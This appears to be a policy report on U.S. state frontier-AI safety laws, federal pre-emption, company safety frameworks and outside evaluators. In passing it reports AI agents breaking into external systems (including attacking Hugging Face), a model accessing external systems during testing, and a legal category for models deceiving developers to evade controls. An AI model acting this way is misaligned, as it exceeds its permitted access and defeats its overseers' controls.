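The full duties apply to a developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a developer must:

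- publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside testers and security for unreleased model weights, and comply with it;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
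- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, but the penalties apply only to larger companies. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore train a very capable model and face no fine under this law. Almost all biological design models fall outside the law. California's DNA screening bill, AB 1864, applies at a later step, when someone orders a sequence.

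The reporting duty is also narrow. Late in the process, legislators limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, as the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company that foils a user's plot probably does not have to report it. The one kind of incident that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

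In California, employees who work on these risks can report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. These protections do not cover most of a company's staff, but California's general whistleblower law does.

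Only the attorney general can seek a penalty. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. A large developer may worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than the penalty.

### Two companies that both comply

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each earn $2 billion a year and have each trained a model over the computing threshold. The models do equally well on biological tests, and either could help a novice with several steps of making a known pathogen.

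Alder commits in its framework to adding strong filters when it can't rule out that a model would significantly help a novice. It pays outside experts to test the model, delays the release by two months to build the filters, and publishes a summary of the test results.

Birch's framework sets the threshold at a model that can complete an entire weapons project without human help. Under the framework, Birch uses outside testers when its managers think they would be useful. Birch's model is far below the threshold, so Birch releases it without new filters and truthfully reports that no outsiders tested it.

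Both companies appear to comply with SB 53, although the attorney general could argue that Birch's threshold leaves out expert-level assistance, which the law names as a source of catastrophic risk. The law only requires Birch to describe how it approaches setting and assessing thresholds, and it gives no official the power to approve or reject the thresholds.

Alder is worse off in one respect, because releasing its model without the filters would break its own framework and could lead to a fine, while Birch can legally do the same thing. This gives a careful company a reason to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely. Even before SB 53 introduced fines for breaking commitments, Stelling and colleagues found company frameworks too vague to show whether a commitment had been kept. A numerical limit like xAI's cap on answers to restricted questions would be much easier to enforce.

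Alder could also loosen its framework. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

The law still bars Birch from telling the public that its model poses no biological risk if its tests suggest otherwise. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Publication also lets customers, journalists and legislators compare Birch with Alder.

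### What companies have published, and what stays secret

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Google published a new version of its framework that April, and Anthropic revised its policy several times during the year. Anthropic's system cards from the autumn include biological test results, and a system card can serve as the report that the law requires developers to publish with a new model. But both companies were publishing such documents before the law required them, so these publications are weak evidence that SB 53 changed what the companies do.

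Outsiders can learn much less about what companies send to the state. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each send the legislature and governor a yearly summary that does not name companies. Enforcement would be easier to see, because the attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty.

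It could be hard to prove that a company has broken its framework, partly because the company is allowed to change it. A company that openly loosens a threshold and explains why has not broken SB 53. The law requires a justification only for a "material" change and does not define the word, so a company might argue that it doesn't need to justify a rewording like Anthropic's CB-2 clarification.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in summer 2026 raise a similar problem. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Unless the agents also deceived their developers in the way the law describes, the companies could argue that they didn't have to report the break-ins to California.

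### How New York and Illinois changed the model

New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. They define large developers by revenue, using California's test, instead of by computing, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

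Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state was the third to pass such a law and the first to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
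| Who has the full duties | Developers with a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same, but described "in detail" | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, with a share of the regulator's costs |
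| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

The shorter deadlines would matter most in an outbreak. All three states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but a company might not realise at first that an incident qualifies.

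New York could become the most demanding of the three states without passing another law. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to write rules that add reporting and publication requirements. The office could require companies to explain their biological thresholds in more detail, but the text does not clearly allow it to set those thresholds.

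### What an Illinois auditor would check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the audit most fully in its engrossed version, which dates from before final passage. Each year the developer hires an outside firm that has experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

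The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. By contrast, the White House accord of September 2026 may result in no public disclosure.

An audit would help with one of SB 53's weaknesses, since someone outside the company would check whether it had followed its framework, but the company could still choose a poor threshold. Birch would probably pass, because the auditor would compare its conduct with the law and its own framework, and Birch has kept to both. An auditor who thought the threshold reckless would have no clear duty to say so.

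### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills meant to make outside checks on AI more trustworthy. SB 813 creates a state system for organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

Under California's SB 813, developers can choose whether to have their models assessed. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says assessors must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. The bill also provides for working groups to identify safety standards. The state must certify assessors by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Illinois's audit duty begins the same day, so its law may create much of the early demand for qualified assessors in California.

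Assessors will find it hard to be independent because testing advanced models is expensive. The same article reports that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the access free, and METR relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR's findings may still be correct, but an assessor that depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A biological assessment that included laboratory work could be even more expensive.

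### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but by the end of November it had not passed a statute doing so for AI, so the three state laws still stood. The main attempts at pre-emption over the previous year were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

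In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have penalised states for enforcing AI laws over a ten-year period. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones within 90 days. The task force started in January 2026, but the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) described the Commerce Department's review as stalled.

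In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when others use their products to break the law. SB 53 would conflict much more with the first request than the second, because it penalises a company for its own failures to publish, report or keep its commitments, rather than for a user's attack.

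A draft bill in June from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have frozen for three years states' power to regulate how companies build AI. In return, it would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The draft is stricter on audits and penalties than any of the three state laws.

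The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the three state laws, but the word "new" makes it arguable whether the bar would apply to rules already in force. In November Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that would override weaker state rules and let states keep stronger ones.

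Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that inconsistent requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses, as Keith reported. This is a good argument about AI law in general but a weak one about these three laws, which use nearly the same definitions. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and those companies could comply everywhere by meeting the strictest version. All three laws also let companies report incidents under equivalent federal rules instead, if the state recognises those rules.

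Opponents say that states acted because Congress did not. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, said in the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which would include a biological attack.

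The case for a national law is stronger for CBRN risks than for most other AI risks, because federal agencies hold the classified knowledge needed to judge some of the tests and a pathogen released in one state would threaten the others. These reasons support a strong federal rule, but pre-empting state laws without one would remove the only American statutes that make large developers follow their safety frameworks.

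Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so avoiding all three would be expensive for a developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created essentially a national framework. The Democrats who take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 may prefer Trahan's floor, but Trump could veto a bill that lets states keep regulating AI development.

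## How companies track the rules and put them into practice

A large AI developer that operates in Europe and California has to comply with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and from January 2027 with New York and Illinois law as well. It may also have signed several voluntary pledges, and NIST could issue more guidance at any time. Someone at the company has to notice each new rule, work out what it requires and make sure staff do it.

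California requires some of this tracking by law. According to the legislative summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. A company can still decide not to adopt a standard, but its framework must explain its approach to standards.

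### From a new rule to a finished test

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is one of the more detailed public accounts of how a company does this. Suppose NIST finishes the guide to measuring uplift that it released in draft in November 2026. At OpenAI, the guide would probably lead to a change in biological testing roughly like this:

1. Staff notice the draft. At least once every 12 months, OpenAI assesses its framework against changes in law, official guidance, industry standards and model capabilities, as well as incidents at other companies.
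2. The company sends NIST its comments before the deadline.
3. Once the guide is final, the legal department works out whether the framework needs to change. Staff match each recommendation to an internal control, such as a minimum number of participants for an uplift study.
4. Someone takes responsibility for the control. OpenAI's American operating company answers for compliance with SB 53, and its Irish subsidiary answers for the EU code.
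5. Staff test the next model before deployment. They start with automated tests that can rule out a dangerous ability, then consider other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, when judging whether the model has reached a threshold.
6. They record why the remaining risk is acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong.
7. OpenAI completes a model report and publishes details of the tests, usually in a system card.
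8. If the framework itself needs a material change, the legal department takes it to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish subsidiary's board. OpenAI then publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The second and third steps are partly guesswork, because OpenAI does not explain in the framework how it comments on drafts or tracks individual requirements. It lists the senior staff who can propose changes, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, but names no one responsible for biological tests. A comment period can open and close between yearly assessments, so OpenAI presumably has a quicker way of following drafts.

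Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of them and found that only Microsoft's clearly made particular senior executives responsible for risks. Seven companies scored 10% or less for committing to test at regular intervals. Naver was an exception, promising to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, which would show whether staff had carried out the earlier steps. Some companies may do more in practice than they have written down.

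Accidents can also prompt a revision. In August 2026, OpenAI began preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### The rules behind OpenAI's framework

OpenAI wrote the May framework mainly for SB 53 and the EU code. It is the safety framework that SB 53 requires in California and the public summary of the full safety and security framework that OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office. OpenAI does not name any other law that the May framework is meant to satisfy, so the company may need to revise the text for New York, where companies must describe their frameworks "in detail".

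The framework covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU code requires companies to assess. Its description of CBRN risk also follows the code closely. The figures it uses for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, come from SB 53.

OpenAI has developed its approach to some of the four risks more than others. For CBRN it has three tiers. At Tier 1, a model offers little more than a search engine, or gives minor help to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 are essentially the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels under new names. OpenAI still has no level for nuclear or radiological weapons, which it promises to keep studying with national security experts. The public framework also does not describe the substitute tests that the EU code allows for classified subjects. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful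 manipulation, which it thinks it can address better by monitoring models after release.

OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework alongside the new framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise kept its Responsible Scaling Policy when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues considered the policy the more comprehensive of the two.

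Companies have good reasons to keep two documents, because lawyers need stable wording that matches the statute, while safety staff need to change their methods as models improve. But SB 53's fines apply to breaches of the framework a company publishes under that law, so a promise that appears only in the other document is probably much harder to enforce.

OpenAI's promises about stopping development have changed. In the version of the Preparedness Framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level. In the May framework, it promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but only implies that further development would also need approval. But the May framework applies to smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of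 billions of dollars in damage.

### One biological test under five rules

Suppose a company wants to know before release whether its new model would help a novice make a known pathogen. Five kinds of rule could apply to that test:

| Rule | Who is bound | Trigger | Evidence | Recipient | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of 2023 | The 16 companies that signed | Release of a major new model | A report with test results that the company can responsibly disclose | The public | None set |
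| OpenAI's May 2026 framework | OpenAI | Planned deployment of a covered model | Test results and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable | OpenAI's decision-makers, with details for the public | None of its own, but a breach can lead to a fine under SB 53 |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Nobody | Development and planned release | Test results and records of how staff obtained them | The public, through regular reports | None |
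| EU code | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | Planned release, then regular updates | A Model Report with results and random samples from each test, usually with outside evaluation | The AI Office | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the AI Act |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Release of a new model | A summary of the assessment that the company's own framework calls for | The public | Up to $1 million per violation |

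A single study could supply most of this evidence. The company would test a version of the model with few safeguards, recruit people whose skills match a likely attacker's, and bring in outside evaluators. It could then use the results in its system card, its California report and its European Model Report. OpenAI plans for this overlap by treating the European and Californian reports as the same kind of document.

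The same study may still not satisfy every rule, partly because the rules use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so it needs a control group that has the internet but no chatbot. In AI 800-1, NIST counts existing AI models among the tools an attacker already has, so its method needs a control group that can use those models. A trial with both control groups would cover both approaches but need about 50% more participants.

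The rules also differ on who must run the test. In-house testing can satisfy SB 53, but the EU code usually requires independent evaluators.

Timing is another problem. California requires regular summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, but staff may use a model for months before the company tests it for release. The EU code generally requires updates every six months for a company's most capable models, but OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether an update is needed. It will skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a better model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

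A biological test also leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which both SB 53 and the EU code cover. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, writes that the voluntary commitments, the EU code and the state laws do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that even seemingly minor disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

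### Companies as authors of the rules

AI companies also try to influence the rules before they have to follow them. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation, eight days apart.

OpenAI's plan, which Khan reproduces with comments, would have Congress adopt the main elements of the three state laws and then override the states. NIST's AI centre would have to test advanced models before release, but it could not block their release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Khan's main worry is that Congress could override state laws immediately, while the centre would need years to develop the tests that are supposed to replace them.

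Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of dangerous AI models. Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. Developers would publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had complied with it. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of each report.

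Several of Anthropic's proposals would fix weaknesses in SB 53:

- The rules would apply to a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if it has little revenue. The computing threshold would be 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.
- Companies would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt.
- Fines would increase with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.
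- Contractors would have whistleblower protection as well as employees.

Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law in place, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026). Even with such a law, Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only on specific subjects and to leave companies open to lawsuits under state law.

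Other parts of the plan suit Anthropic. It already publishes system cards and regular risk reports, so rivals that don't would have more to change. The plan omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although SB 53 covers all three and Anthropic's own thresholds cover chemical ones. It would give companies 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A federal law that copied the 15-day deadline and overrode state reporting rules would give companies more time than those two states do.

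Anthropic also wants mandatory DNA screening and enforceable biosafety standards for privately funded laboratories. Other industries would bear most of the cost, as with the June open letter on screening.

Companies also influence the rules in less visible ways. They commented on several drafts of the EU code, and OpenAI says it uses feedback from the Frontier Model Forum when assessing risks. The Forum's work may matter more now that SB 53 refers to industry consensus. If the Forum's members agree on a weak way to measure biological uplift, each can call it best practice in its own framework.

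Governments have good reasons to listen to AI companies. As Khan points out, testing an advanced model takes access, methods and skilled people that the government does not yet have. Rules written without the companies might require tests that nobody can run. But a company that helps write a test can steer it towards what it already does well. Khan argues that open public consultation helps prevent this, and notes that OpenAI's plan leaves it out.

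A company's proposal is more convincing when it would burden the company itself. Anthropic's support for a power to block its own models therefore deserves more weight than its call for DNA screening, though Congress may never give anyone that power.

### How outsiders grade the companies

Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written in their frameworks, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. A definite commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so companies can challenge particular judgements.

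Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42 at 24%. Eight companies scored 20% or less, and Cohere was last at 8%. The criteria come from much older industries, so a low score does not mean that a company has done almost nothing.

Some of the areas where companies scored lowest matter for biological weapons. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

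No company scored above 10% on setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. That score seems harsh on xAI, which has a numerical limit on answers to restricted questions, but the general criticism is fair.

The study also covers Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 rewrite, and it leaves out OpenAI's May framework. SaferAI, the non-profit where the researchers worked, helped G42 write the framework that came third. The researchers disclose this, but an outside check of G42's score would be useful.

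The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't trace how a grade was reached as closely as they can in the Stelling study.

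Five companies appear in both:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, framework score | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings broadly agree, although Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for describing specific threats and marked Google DeepMind down for wording that leaves room for discretion.

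In the index, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Mistral AI signed the EU code but came last overall, which suggests that a company can accept a regulator's rules and still disclose very little to the public.

The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. But the institute noted that several companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The law may be prompting companies to publish more detail even as they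 weaken their voluntary commitments.

Another index, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures how open companies are. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the criteria and added new companies. A company can also be open about its training data while saying little about weapons risks. IBM scored 95, even though by the end of 2025 it had not published the kind of safety framework it promised at Seoul.

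### What a grader can verify

Outsiders can easily check whether a promised document exists. Stelling and colleagues noted, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising in its framework to share test results. Outsiders can also compare an old framework with a new one fairly easily, provided someone has kept a copy.

Anyone with access to a released model can test how it behaves. In December 2026 the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that tests models on 17 benchmarks. The results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Such tests are more useful for judging a company's filters than rereading its framework.

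Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. One of Nvidia's open models scored worst on resistance to hidden malicious instructions, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

Testing a company's public product shows how well its safeguards work, but it may not show how much the model could help if someone removed them. Outsiders can test this on open-weight models, which they can run and modify, but they need the company's cooperation to test it on closed models.

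Much of what the rules require happens inside the company, so an outside grader can't tell whether staff tested a model properly, whether managers overruled a worrying result or whether the weights are secure. Someone with access to staff and internal records could find out more. OpenAI has started to allow some of this access through what Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators".

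### Who would accredit the evaluators

A company that has to hire an evaluator may look for a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that the government license evaluators and rate them on criteria such as how rigorously they explain their reasoning. In the most serious cases, the government could randomly assign a highly rated evaluator to a company. A shared industry fund could pay evaluators so that none depended on one developer's money.

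SB 813, which sets out California's voluntary scheme, allows an evaluator to accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses if the fees do not depend on the result, according to the final text in GovBuddy. The state must set up a way to suspend or remove evaluators that takes account of conflicts of interest, misleading applications and poor cybersecurity. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers may notice when a proposed standard favours one company, but they could also agree on a standard that all their companies can easily meet.

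Companies have some reason to use the California system voluntarily. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider that the company was audited under one of the standards identified through SB 813. An audit would not settle the case, but it could help show that the company had been careful.

Khan suggests the government might do the assessments itself. This could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry, since there are only about five leading American developers to cover. Anthropic also thinks a government agency should ideally be able to do this work. NIST's AI centre is an obvious candidate, but it would need more staff and stronger protection from political pressure.

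A private evaluator could hire experts on biological and chemical risks, but government testers would probably still have to assess nuclear risks.
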